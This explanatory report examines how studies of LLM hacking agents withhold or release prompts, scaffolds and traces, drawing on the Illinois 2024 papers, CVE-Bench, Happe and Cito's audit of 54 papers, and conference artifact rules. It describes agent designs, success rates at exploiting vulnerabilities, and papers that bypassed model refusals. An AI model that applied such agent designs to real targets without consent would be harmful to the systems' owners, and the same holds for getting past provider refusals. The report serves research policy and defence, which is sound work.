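# Withholding the prompts and code of hacking agents, and what it costs independent replication

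## What a hacking-agent study contains and which parts can be held back

A hacking agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software tools and set to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Research groups have built such agents since 2023, usually with the stated aim of making security testing available to more people or of preparing defenders. A typical paper reports how many test systems the agent broke into. Some authors publish only that result and withhold the instructions they gave the model, the code that ran it or the records of its attacks, because they fear that criminals would use them. Outsiders then can't rerun the experiment or see how the agent succeeded. How much this hinders replication, and how much safety it adds, depends a good deal on which part the authors withhold.

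### The loop inside an agent

An LLM by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is a model run in a loop with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses. For example, to find out when a library closes on Saturdays, the program sends the model the question, the text of the library's home page and a list of possible actions, such as opening a link. The model chooses the link marked "Visit us", and the program opens it and sends back the new page. The model finds the opening hours there and writes its answer. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

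A hacking agent runs the same loop with a different goal. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) gave models an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and told them to become root, the administrator account, which has full control of the machine. Their program, hackingBuddyGPT, lets the model either run a command or try a username and password. It passes each command to the machine, adds the output to the history the model sees next, and in the basic set-up stops after 60 rounds.

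### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a system do what its owner forbids, and an exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of it. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) compares two versions of Beego, a framework for building websites. Version 2.3.5 is vulnerable because it copies text from a request into the web page unchanged. The exploit is text with a hidden script, which can then run in a visitor's browser. Version 2.3.6 contains the patch, or repair, which encodes the text so that the browser only displays it.

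The Beego flaw is listed as CVE-2025-30223 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue. The catalogue has one record for each vulnerability, according to the glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. The CVE Program's *Terminology* lists "CVE" on its own as ambiguous, since it can mean the number, the record, the list or the programme. In papers on hacking agents, it nearly always means the record or its number.

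A patch protects only the people who install it. For a website that still runs Beego 2.3.5, the flaw is a one-day vulnerability. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a vulnerability that is public but not yet patched in the system under attack. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about.) An attacker can read the public description of a one-day vulnerability, but many descriptions leave out the steps for exploiting it. A hacking agent might take over the work of finding those steps.

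### The parts and their two uses

Fang and colleagues describe their agent as made up of a model, a prompt, an agent framework and tools. A study also needs a target for the agent to attack and someone to judge whether the attack worked. Anything in the study that others could run or inspect is an artifact.

| Part | What an attacker could gain | What a checker needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | A tip about which model to use | Repeating the experiment on the same model |
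| Prompt: the written instructions to the model | Wording that keeps the model on task or gets it past a refusal | Seeing how much help the model had |
| Scaffold: the code that supplies tools, memory and the loop | A working program that accepts new targets | Rerunning the experiment, finding bugs |
| Tools, such as a browser or terminal | Little, as most are public | Knowing which actions the model could take |
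| Reference documents | A good selection of public material | Judging whether the documents held the answers |
| Target systems | Machines to practise on | Attacking the same flaws, judging their difficulty |
| Success test | Almost nothing | Telling real successes from false ones |
| Traces: full records of each run | Commands that worked, for use wherever the same flaw exists | Following successes and failures step by step |

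Researchers seldom own the model they use. They often rent it from a company such as OpenAI, which can log what customers do and refuse requests that look like attacks. Some companies run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions on security work. The choice of model can decide the result. When Fang and colleagues put ten models into the same framework, only GPT-4 exploited any vulnerabilities. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, want authors to name exact versions and test at least two models, so that readers can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

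Researchers replicating a study may need a prompt that would be of little use to an attacker. *LLMs as Hackers* prints its main prompt in full. The prompt is a few lines long and gives the model a username and password, sets the goal of becoming root, and has slots for the history and an optional hint. One hint is "the root password might be in the bash history", a file of past commands. With hints of this sort, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 66% to 83% in one configuration. No attacker needs that hint, but researchers replicating the result do, because finding a password is harder without being told where to look. Other prompts are riskier to publish, especially those written to stop a model from refusing.

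Reference documents raise a similar problem. In one experiment, Happe and colleagues gave the model pages from HackTricks, a public wiki of attack techniques. The Linux sections came to 173,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for the model to take in, so they selected the articles related to their test cases by hand, which reduced the total to 67,000. The material was already public. A checker learns from the list of selected articles that the model worked from notes chosen for these tests.

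The same team built twelve virtual machines as targets, each with a single planted weakness, and created and destroyed them afresh for every run. Success was easy to judge, since the model either became root or did not. It is harder to judge for exploits against real software. Chen looked at a script that was supposed to exploit CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The script crashed the vulnerable version, as it should, but when Chen ran it on the version with the official fix, it crashed that one too. It was passing an empty value to a function that cannot handle one in any version, and it had never touched the flaw. Running an exploit against the repaired software, where a genuine exploit should fail, is called a patched-version check, and the Beego exploit passed it.

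Readers also need to know how the researchers count successes. Fang and colleagues report "pass at 5", the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in five attempts. GPT-4 scored 87% on that measure and 40% when every attempt counted separately.

### Old traces and reusable scaffolds

The contrast between the two uses is sharpest in a release that contains both a scaffold and its traces. Cochise is a hacking agent from TU Wien in Vienna, whose researchers have published several such agents openly. Its scaffold is 630 lines of code, and it attacks networks of Windows machines from a foothold inside them. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, designed it so that users can change the scenario prompt and move to a new environment. That is convenient for other researchers and would be for a burglar as well. In Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, an audit of 54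 papers on hacking agents, the same two authors call agents of this type "deployable, re-pointable", and warn that anyone who obtains one can aim it at a target that never consented. (They think the danger from Cochise itself small, on the ground that its skill comes from the model.)

Each trace logs the exact text sent to the model, the raw reply, every command and whatever the target sent back. The runs took place on Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers that takes up roughly 190 GB of disk. A replay program shows a finished run without executing any of its commands, so a student with a laptop can watch the agent take over a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts, and see which command did it. An attacker who reads the same log learns how a badly kept practice network fell to common weaknesses, but still has to find a network with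 the same weaknesses and adapt the commands to it.

Some traces are still unsafe to publish. If the target is real software with a one-day vulnerability, a successful trace contains a working exploit, and some users of that software will not have installed the patch. Logs as complete as those of Cochise also include the prompt. Authors who want to publish their traces but withhold the prompt would have to edit it out, and anyone checking the results would have to trust that the edits did not remove other relevant evidence.

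### Reproduction, replication and inspection

Outsiders can check a result in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. *Artifact Review and Badging*, guidance from ACM, the main association of computer scientists, defines reproducibility as an independent group getting the same result with the authors' own artifacts, and replicability as the group getting it with artifacts it developed completely independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* swapped the two words in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round.

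Chen attempted small-scale reproductions using the published materials of 18 papers on LLM-driven vulnerability work. The materials from ten papers ran to completion without changes, and those from one more did after Chen installed missing software. A completed run doesn't by itself confirm a paper's result, but it is needed to produce something to compare. It helps if authors identify the exact version of the code they used. Happe and Cito did this for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), an earlier study with Cochise, and also released the agent and the raw logs.

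Replication requires less from the original authors. Separate teams have roughly replicated the claim that GPT-4 hacks better than GPT-3.5. Deng and colleagues, whose PentestGPT relies on a human to carry out the model's suggestions, got into six of ten machines with GPT-4 and two with GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues built a different agent, AutoAttacker, and completed 14 of 14 objectives with GPT-4 and three with GPT-3.5. Happe and colleagues, who describe both results, also found GPT-4 better on their own machines. The teams agree only on which model is better. A particular success rate is much harder to replicate, because a team that gets a lower figure cannot tell whether the original was wrong or its own prompt was worse.

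Inspecting evidence means reading what the authors recorded or wrote, without running it. Chen opened a folder that was supposed to contain a test of CVE-2023-25668 and could see from the script alone that it triggered a different flaw, CVE-2023-25676. Readers can also use traces to check how an agent behaved, such as whether it found the weakness itself or copied a solution from the web. Inspection cannot show whether the result would recur in another run, and it depends on the authors sharing every run, including the failures.

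### How coordinated disclosure works

Long before LLMs, security researchers had a procedure for dangerous findings called coordinated disclosure, or "responsible disclosure" to those who favour it. Someone who discovers a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker, the two agree on a time for the repair, and the details are published after the maker issues a patch. A flaw can receive a CVE number before it is made public. *What is CVE?*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports, advises finders of an unpublished flaw to ask the vendor for a number if the vendor is among the organisations that may assign them. The alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing at once so that defenders have to act. According to Happe and colleagues' paper on ethics, vendors and official response teams prefer coordination, while many practitioners have regarded full disclosure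 as essential to making defenders aware. Some researchers who study hacking agents also notify the company that supplies the model before they publish, but a hacking agent has no single flaw for anyone to patch.

### Reasons for a missing artifact

A reader who finds no code cannot infer why it is missing. In the strict sense, authors withhold something only when they say they are keeping it back for safety, as Fang and colleagues did with their prompt at OpenAI's request. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited, only four gave security as their reason for releasing nothing or limiting access, and 23 did not mention availability at all. Some of the silent authors may have had safety in mind, but others may have run out of time or never considered whether to release anything.

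Companies keep material secret to protect a product, though they may also cite safety, and this hinders checking just as much as withholding it for safety alone. *LLMs as Hackers* mentions WormGPT and FraudGPT, models that darknet vendors advertise to criminals, and notes that nobody can independently verify the vendors' claims because everything is behind a paywall.

Neglect can also make materials unusable or unavailable. Five of the 18 sets of materials that Chen tried to run lacked a list of the other software they depend on. Two further collections were on a site for anonymous peer review, where links expire after the review ends. Chen could open both at the first check, but the links had expired by the time Chen returned to download them.

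## The University of Illinois studies of 2024 and what they kept back

Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three papers on hacking agents between February and June 2024. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and exploited from half to nearly nine-tenths of the vulnerabilities, depending on the test set. The group withheld its prompts and code each time. It gave reasons in the first two papers and did not mention the withholding in the third. In 2025, however, it released CVE-Bench, a collection of test tasks that comes with working exploits.

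### February: test websites

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, tested whether an agent could break into a website without knowing its vulnerabilities beforehand. They built test sites with 15 vulnerabilities and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack harms nobody. They rated four of the vulnerabilities easy, six medium and five hard. For each one, the agent had a goal, such as stealing users' private information, and ten minutes to reach it, because the OpenAI service they used cut off longer runs.

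The agent could operate a web browser, type commands into a terminal and run Python code. It could also consult six documents about web hacking from the public web. The whole agent took as few as 85 lines of code. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities (73.3%) within five attempts, and 42.7% of its individual attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 exploited one vulnerability, and eight open-source models exploited none.

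The authors then tested GPT-4 without the documents, without the prompt's detailed instructions, and without either. With just one of the two removed, the agent exploited no hard vulnerabilities and only a few medium ones. With both removed, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5. The documents and the prompt therefore accounted for much of the result, and the authors withheld both.

The authors outlined the prompt and the six documents. The prompt encouraged the model to be creative, try different strategies, follow promising ones to the end and switch when one failed. One document covered web hacking in general and the other five covered three types of flaw. The authors withheld their titles because of the "sensitivity of this work", although all six documents were already public. They also gave few details of the test sites, which the security researcher Chris Rohlf complained about in his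 review, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024).

In the paper's impact statement, the authors justify the secrecy by citing the custom in traditional security research of describing a method in general terms but holding back the code and detailed instructions, so that others have time to put protections in place. They judged that the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits. They offered the details to researchers on request and told OpenAI about the findings before publication, but they mention no request from OpenAI. Unlike researchers who follow coordinated disclosure, they set no date or condition for a later release.

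Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's public service did not block autonomous hacking at the time, so the prompt probably had no refusals to overcome. One possible reason for keeping a prompt secret, that it might get a model past its refusals, therefore seems not to apply here.

The same paper also describes an ordinary disclosure case. The authors pointed the agent at about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained, and it found a vulnerability on one of them. They could not find contact details for the site's creator and kept the site's identity secret until they could report the flaw.

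### April: one-day vulnerabilities

An agent's success on home-made websites is weak evidence that it can hack real software. For the one-day paper in April, Fang and colleagues collected 15 vulnerabilities that others had found in real programs. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue, and the other, a database attack called ACIDRain, came from an academic paper. Thieves had used a form of ACIDRain to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The set included website software, Python packages and a program for managing containers (isolated packages of software). Eight of the 15 vulnerabilities were rated high or critical in severity.

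The researchers excluded commercial software whose code they could not get. They also could not reproduce many open-source vulnerabilities, because the dependencies were not listed, the containers were broken, or the descriptions were too vague to follow. The remaining 15 vulnerabilities were therefore comparatively easy to set up, which may also have made them easier to attack.

The agent was simple. It used ReAct, a published method in which the model alternates between reasoning about the next step and taking it. The implementation came from LangChain, a public software library. The agent had a browser, a terminal, web search results, a file editor and a code interpreter. Its prompt was 1,056 tokens long, roughly two pages of text, and encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. The code was 91 lines long, including debugging and logging.

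Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities in at least one of five runs, a pass at 5 of 86.7%. Its success rate per run was 40.0%, or 30 of 75 runs. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models scored zero. ZAP and Metasploit, two widely used vulnerability scanners, also scored zero, although the researchers could not run them on several of the vulnerabilities.

The authors gave mundane explanations for GPT-4's two failures. The agent could not navigate Iris, a web application whose menus depend on JavaScript. The detailed description of the other flaw, in a program called Hertzbeat, was in Chinese, and the authors suspected that this confused an agent prompted in English.

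The cost of a successful exploit also depends on the per-run success rate. An average run cost $3.52, nearly all of it for text the model had to read, such as full web pages and terminal output. At a 40% success rate, that comes to $8.80 per success. The authors compare this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and describe their figures as estimates meant only to show trends.

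When the researchers removed the CVE description, GPT-4's pass at 5 fell to 7%, or one vulnerability out of 15. The agent identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of those. An average run took 21.3 actions without the description, only slightly fewer than the 24.3 with it. The researchers concluded that finding a flaw was harder for the agent than exploiting it, and that a separate planning component might help.

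Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the model could not have learned about them in training. The authors report that the agent identified 55.6% of these without a description, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine does, and GPT-4 had exploited nine of these newer vulnerabilities with the description, so the authors may have divided by the wrong total. Their records of the runs would show whether they did.

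The paper keeps its prompt secret but reports many other details. It names all 15 vulnerabilities, with CVE numbers, publication dates and severity scores where these exist. It also lists the agent's tools and gives the average number of actions for each vulnerability, from 10.6 for the container program to 48.6 for one WordPress plugin. Another team could set up the same software and attack it with its own agent. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Rohlf used the list of vulnerabilities to look for public exploits and found them for 11 of the 15. An agent that could search the web could have reached these exploits.

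### OpenAI's request

As in February, the authors told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and this time they report its response. They write in the ethics statement that OpenAI "explicitly requested that we do not release our prompts to the broader public", so they would make the prompts available only on request. They don't give OpenAI's reasons or an end date for the request.

Elsewhere in the paper they say they withheld the prompt "for ethical reasons", as in their earlier work. Both explanations can be true. The group reported no such request when it withheld a prompt in February, so it might well have withheld the April prompt without one.

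According to the authors, the request covers only the prompts. The ethics statement does not explain why the code, the traces and the working test set-ups are also missing, so in the strict sense the authors withheld only the prompt.

They also argue that many papers on advanced models and on security leave out specific details for ethical reasons. Their example is the paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3, which won a best-paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They conclude that withholding the details of their prompts follows best practice.

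A few pages earlier, Fang and colleagues had noted that an agent Phuong and colleagues recently tested on hacking tasks seemed to do much worse than their own. They could not tell why, because Phuong's team had not published the details of its agent either. They guessed that the difference lay mostly in the prompt.

### June: teams of agents

When the April agent had no description of the flaw, it would try several variations of one type of attack and never go back to try another type, which hurt its results. In June, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, addressed this by dividing the work among several agents. They call the system HPTSA, for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents. A planning agent explores the website and decides what looks worth attacking. A manager agent then chooses among six specialist agents, most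 of them devoted to a single type of flaw, and passes on what earlier attempts have found. Each specialist has its own prompt, based on a common template, and five or six documents from the web.

The title uses "zero-day" in an unusual sense. These flaws all had public CVE entries, dated between February and May 2024. They were zero-day only for the model, whose training data ended in December 2023 and which received no description of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the agents were not finding new vulnerabilities.

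HPTSA scored 53% on pass at 5 and succeeded in 33.3% of runs. The two scanners again scored zero. Without descriptions, the April agent's pass at 5 was lower by a factor of 2.7, which implies about 20% on the new set of vulnerabilities. When the authors removed the specialists' documents, or replaced the specialists with one general agent, the success rate per run fell to about a quarter.

Four of the vulnerabilities had already appeared in the April paper, including a flaw in alf.io, a ticket reservation system. The April agent exploited this flaw when given the CVE description. HPTSA failed because the address of the vulnerable part of the program appears nowhere on the website.

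The authors say they checked by hand that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities with search engines. They also read the traces to decide whether an attack had succeeded, which took some judgement. In one attempt they describe, an agent exploited a real flaw of the right type in the right program, but not the one in the CVE entry. They noticed the difference, but the paper only outlines a few runs, so readers have to trust that they noticed it every time.

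The paper also contains discrepancies that readers cannot resolve. The researchers say they tested 15 vulnerabilities, but their tables list 14. The success rates fit a total of 15 (53% is eight out of 15), so one vulnerability is probably missing from the tables. The cost estimate of $24.39 per successful exploit is harder to explain. It assumes an overall success rate of 18%, but the results section reports 33.3%, which would give about $13 at the same cost of $4.39 per run. The 18% may be left over from an earlier draft, but only someone with the traces could check by counting the successes.

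The June paper, as first posted, has no ethics statement, full prompts or code. The authors don't explain why they left out the prompts and code, or offer them on request. They also don't say whether they told OpenAI. The lack of explanation may have been an oversight, since the same five people had given their reasons in February, but someone who read only the June paper would not know they had a policy.

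### The three papers side by side

| Part | February: websites | April: one-day vulnerabilities | June: teams of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, exact version not given | GPT-4, with the end date of its training data | Exact version of GPT-4 Turbo |
| Prompt | Outline published; text withheld but offered to researchers | Outline and length published; text withheld but offered on request | Common template mentioned; text absent without a reason |
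| Scaffold | Design published; code withheld | Design published; code absent without a reason | Design published; code absent without a reason |
| Reference documents | Topics published; titles withheld | None listed apart from CVE descriptions | Number published; titles absent without a reason |
| Targets | Types of flaw published; sites absent | All 15 named; test set-ups absent | 14 named; test set-ups absent |
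| Traces | A few runs in outline, average number of actions | A few runs in outline, average number of actions | A few runs in outline |

Over these months, the group disclosed more about its targets and its model but explained less about why it left things out. It is unclear whether Kang has publicly replied to Rohlf's criticisms, or whether the group has since published any of the prompts. Nearly a year after the June paper, *AutoPentest* (2025), which describes another team's hacking agent, still listed HPTSA as not open source in a comparison of such systems.

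### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench*, the group's benchmark of March 2025, supplies much of what the earlier papers lacked. It consists of 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Every task comes with containers that hold the vulnerable application, so other teams don't have to rebuild old software. It also comes with a reference exploit, which reproduces the flaw to confirm that the target is vulnerable.

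A working exploit is arguably more useful to an attacker than a prompt that tells a model to be creative and not give up, because it works immediately against anyone still running the old version. The flaws were already in the public catalogue, which may have made the group more comfortable including exploits, but the flaws in the April paper were also in the catalogue.

*CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on self-improving hacking agents, reports that the original CVE-Bench agents exploited at most 12.5% of the vulnerabilities when given a description and 10% without one. The April 2024 agent had exploited 86.7% with descriptions. This gap doesn't show that the April figure was wrong, because the two studies used different vulnerabilities and agents. Only two of the April vulnerabilities had a severity score above 9, and the April agent's secret prompt may have made it better. Someone with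 that prompt could run the April agent on the CVE-Bench tasks and see how much of the gap remains.

Scores have since risen steeply. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for its model GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0 of the benchmark. A later audit found problems in how that version judged success. Version 2.0 corrected them, and version 2.1.0 made one test stricter by requiring an agent to run code on the server, where uploading an arbitrary file had been enough. *CyberEvolver* uses the newest version because of these changes, so its results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 90%.

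## How often research papers withhold, and what conferences require

In two of its three 2024 papers, the Illinois group explained why it withheld material. Few authors in the field do so. In Happe and Cito's audit, most authors who released neither code nor prompts did not mention the omission. Two leading security conferences, USENIX Security and ACM CCS, now require authors to share their materials or justify withholding them.

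### How Happe and Cito chose and coded the papers

The audit covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution is an agent that carries out attacks itself, with results from actual runs. Agents that wait for a person to approve each command also counted. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, evaluations of models' abilities, chatbots that only give advice, programs that write exploits but don't attack anything, and threat reports from industry. They also left out agents that only solve self-contained puzzles from hacking competitions. The audit therefore excludes CVE-Bench and the reports that AI companies publish about their own models.

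On 8 June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Scopus has poor coverage of preprints, which are posted online without peer review, and many papers on hacking agents exist only in that form. Ten days later, they therefore took two early, highly cited papers, screened 186 later works that cite them, and kept 19 preprints. The two starting papers were the one describing PentestGPT and Happe and Cito's own *Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023). The final list includes the Illinois papers of April and June 2024 but not the February one.

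The audit scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentions that criminals could misuse the agent and whether it advises defenders. The points came from the conferences' 2026 rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. For release, the audit recorded whether the authors published their code, printed only their offensive prompts, withheld or restricted material on stated security grounds, or wrote nothing about availability. It did not record whether they published traces. If they published the code but withheld a dangerous prompt, the paper would count as open, so the audit can miss partial withholding.

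### Explicit withholding is rare and silence is common

Authors published their code in 21 papers (39%) and only their prompts in six (11%). In four papers (7%), they withheld material or restricted access for stated security reasons, and in 23 (43%) they wrote nothing about it. The peer-reviewed papers and the preprints differ a good deal:

| What the authors released | Papers from Scopus | Preprints | Total |
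|---|---|---|---|
| Code or offensive prompts | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Nothing, or restricted access, for stated security reasons | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing, with no mention of availability | 21 | 2 | 23 |

Nearly all the papers with no statement about availability had passed peer review, so their reviewers evidently did not insist on one. At least four of these papers are no more than five pages long and may not have had room for it.

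Two of the four papers whose authors explicitly withheld material come from the Illinois group. The other two describe WiFiPenTester, an agent for testing wireless networks, and a system of cooperating agents by Somma and colleagues. Happe and Cito list the Illinois paper of June 2024 as having a separate ethics section. The first posted version has no such section, so they probably read a later one. If they had also included the February paper by Fang and colleagues, the count of papers with explicitly withheld material would be five out of 55.

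### Safeguards in open and closed papers

Happe and Cito also looked for anything the authors did to protect the public from their agents. As concrete safeguards, they counted reporting a flaw to whoever could fix it, restricting access to the agent, and advising defenders on attacks by LLMs in particular. Eight of the 54 papers had one. Far more authors saw the danger: 31 papers acknowledge that somebody could misuse the agent, and 49 describe how the authors kept it from doing damage in their own lab. (In nine papers, the authors bypassed a model's refusals, and none of them reported telling the provider.)

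Happe and Cito found a concrete safeguard in four of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, and in four of the 27 that released neither. The second group combines four papers that withheld material for stated security reasons with 23 silent ones, and the safeguard in those four was the withholding itself. When Happe and Cito also counted generic advice to defenders, such as hardening their systems, 11 of the releasing papers (41%) had some safeguard, against seven of the others (26%). Four of those seven are the explicit withholders, so only three of the 23 silent papers offered defenders any advice.

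The gap between 41% and 26% is only four papers and could easily be due to chance. It also depends on why authors withheld their code, which some didn't say. If they all did so to prevent misuse, every paper that withheld code had a safeguard. Under this assumption, which Happe and Cito treat as the most charitable case, the number of papers with some safeguard rises from 17 to 38. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that authors who publish their agents take more care than authors who don't.

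The coding method gives other reasons for caution. Happe coded all the papers and discussed the hard cases with Cito. Two LLMs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also coded them from the same codebook. Happe and Cito reviewed every conflict but don't report how many there were. They judged only what was in the papers, and they describe a missing statement as a gap in reporting, without accusing anyone. An author who sent the code to everyone who asked, or posted it a month after publication, could still count as silent.

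The auditors also have a stake in the matter. Five of the 54 papers have at least one auditor as an author, and all five came with code or prompts. Of the other 49, 22 did. The auditors' own *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* is one of the four releasing papers with a concrete safeguard, and it justifies open release as being "in line with community consensus in the security domain". There is little sign of that consensus among people who build hacking agents, since fewer than half published their code.

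### What the conferences require

Security researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, whose organisers set the conditions in a yearly call for papers. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 such calls from the four leading conferences, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS, and interviewed 20 researchers. They found that the four still expect different things of authors on ethics. This can catch authors out. When USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, over 20% of submissions failed in the first round, mostly because they had no such section. (Ben Stock, one of the study's authors, is also a co-chair of USENIX Security 2026.)

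The most demanding ethics rules are in USENIX Security's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026). Authors must identify who could be harmed by the research or its publication, describe what they did to reduce the harm, list the harm that remains, and explain why they decided to publish. The organisers say that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. They also do not accept precedent as a defence, because a practice that was once right may become wrong as circumstances change. In February 2024, Fang and colleagues defended their secrecy partly as common practice in traditional security research. At USENIX Security, they would now have to justify it on other grounds.

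The same call also sets rules on open science. Authors must list every artifact that readers need to evaluate the paper, and reviewers must be able to access each one from the day of submission. Authors who can't share an artifact must explain why in the paper. The organisers' examples of reasons include licensing restrictions, harm connected with the people studied, and the need "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

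USENIX Security explains how this exemption works in a separate call for artifacts. If the reviewers don't accept the authors' justification, the authors must provide the artifact or the paper loses its place at the conference. An accepted justification covers only the sensitive material, such as an exploit for a zero-day flaw, and the authors must still publish everything else. If they also restrict access to harmless files, the organisers withdraw the paper's acceptance. For the sensitive files, the organisers recommend archives such as Zenodo, which offer permanent storage with restricted access.

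Authors may also submit secret material for testing. At least two committee members examine it in confidence and may not keep copies. The paper can earn a badge for reproduced results even if the public never sees the files. This testing is optional, and the compulsory check covers only whether the promised artifacts are available.

The exemption is easy to overlook because it is not in USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a short web page where the organisers describe sharing as mandatory and threaten immediate rejection.

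ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has similar terms. Authors must justify each artifact they don't share, and the reasons listed as examples include responsible disclosure and "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely". The organisers encourage these authors to supply a partial, redacted or synthetic version that still lets reviewers judge the method. An author might, for example, submit traces with the working exploits blacked out. Reviewers may reject a paper if an unjustified gap stops them from evaluating a central claim. ACM AsiaCCS, a related conference, has a looser rule in its *Call for Papers* for 2027, under which authors with "valid reasons" for not providing artifacts should state them.

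The other two leading conferences, IEEE S&P and NDSS, leave the choice to authors. Both "strongly" encourage them to share artifacts, and both keep that wording for 2027. They take ethics more seriously than sharing. IEEE S&P has a committee that examines papers with possible ethical problems, and NDSS reviewers may reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is.

| Conference in 2026 | Ethics section | Artifacts | Duty of an author who withholds |
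|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Compulsory, with harms and countermeasures | Compulsory at submission | Convince the reviewers and publish the rest |
| ACM CCS | Compulsory if the work raises ethical concerns | Due within three days of submission | Justify each missing artifact |
| IEEE S&P | Compulsory, but may consist of the word "None" | Voluntary | None under the artifact rules |
| NDSS | Optional | Voluntary | None under the artifact rules |

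### Where the duty to limit harm meets the duty to share

USENIX Security requires researchers who build a hacking agent to justify either withholding it or publishing it. Withholding the agent is the most direct way to keep it from criminals, but reviewers have to accept the justification. Researchers who publish it have to list misuse among the remaining harms and explain why they went ahead. The organisers offer little help with weighing the duty to share work against the duty to limit harm. They mention tools that let both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster, but only ask researchers to think broadly about the good and bad effects when they choose a project and when they publish.

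The exemptions at USENIX Security and ACM CCS also fit some artifacts better than others, because they are written for authors who withhold a method only until defences are ready. They suit an unpatched flaw, which can be disclosed once it is patched, and a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, because the provider can change the model. They are harder to apply to a scaffold that works with any model, or to an agent that attacks flaws for which patches already exist. In those cases, authors would have to name a defence that is not yet ready, or persuade the reviewers with a reason that is not among the policies' examples.

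Under these rules, the April 2024 paper on one-day vulnerabilities could have cited OpenAI's request as the reason for withholding its prompts, and the reviewers would have had to decide whether a company's request was sufficient. Its authors would probably have had to publish the code, the traces and the test set-ups, or give a separate reason for withholding each.

Authors who say nothing would fare worse, because they give reviewers no justification to consider. Happe and Cito overlook this change. They compared the 54 papers only with the conferences' ethics rules, and they predict that authors will satisfy most of those rules by describing harms without preventing any. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed similarly worried that too many rules would lead authors to have an LLM write the ethics section. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions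 of release, which USENIX Security and ACM CCS already do in their open-science rules.

Even so, the rules may affect few papers on hacking agents. Only two of the 35 papers from Scopus appeared at any of the six conferences whose ethics rules Happe and Cito compared. These were PentestGPT at USENIX Security in 2024 and an agent called Perses at AsiaCCS in 2025, and both came with code or prompts. The four papers that explicitly withhold material are all in the audit as preprints, and nobody has to approve an author's reasons for withholding before a preprint goes online.

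## The case for withholding and telling the model provider first

The Illinois group defended its secrecy in only a few sentences. The fuller argument is that publishing a prompt or scaffold makes attacks easier, including for some people who could not have built the tool themselves, while the headline result is enough to warn everyone else. Authors who wait can still publish later, but they cannot undo a release, and defenders can use the delay to prepare. Telling the model's provider first is supposed to make the delay more useful, because the provider can watch for the attack and block it.

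### What attackers gain from a published agent

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing research that criminals could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A well-funded state team gains little from a published agent because it can write its own, and someone who can't get the software to run gains little either. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it.

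Who benefits from publication depends on which part authors publish. An idea is most useful to experts, who can turn it into a program. Finished code matters more to people with less skill, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A scaffold that needs only a paid account with a model provider and the address of a target would help even people with very little skill. A prompt alone would help fewer people because they would still have to write the code around it, although the Illinois agents of February and April 2024 needed fewer than a hundred lines.

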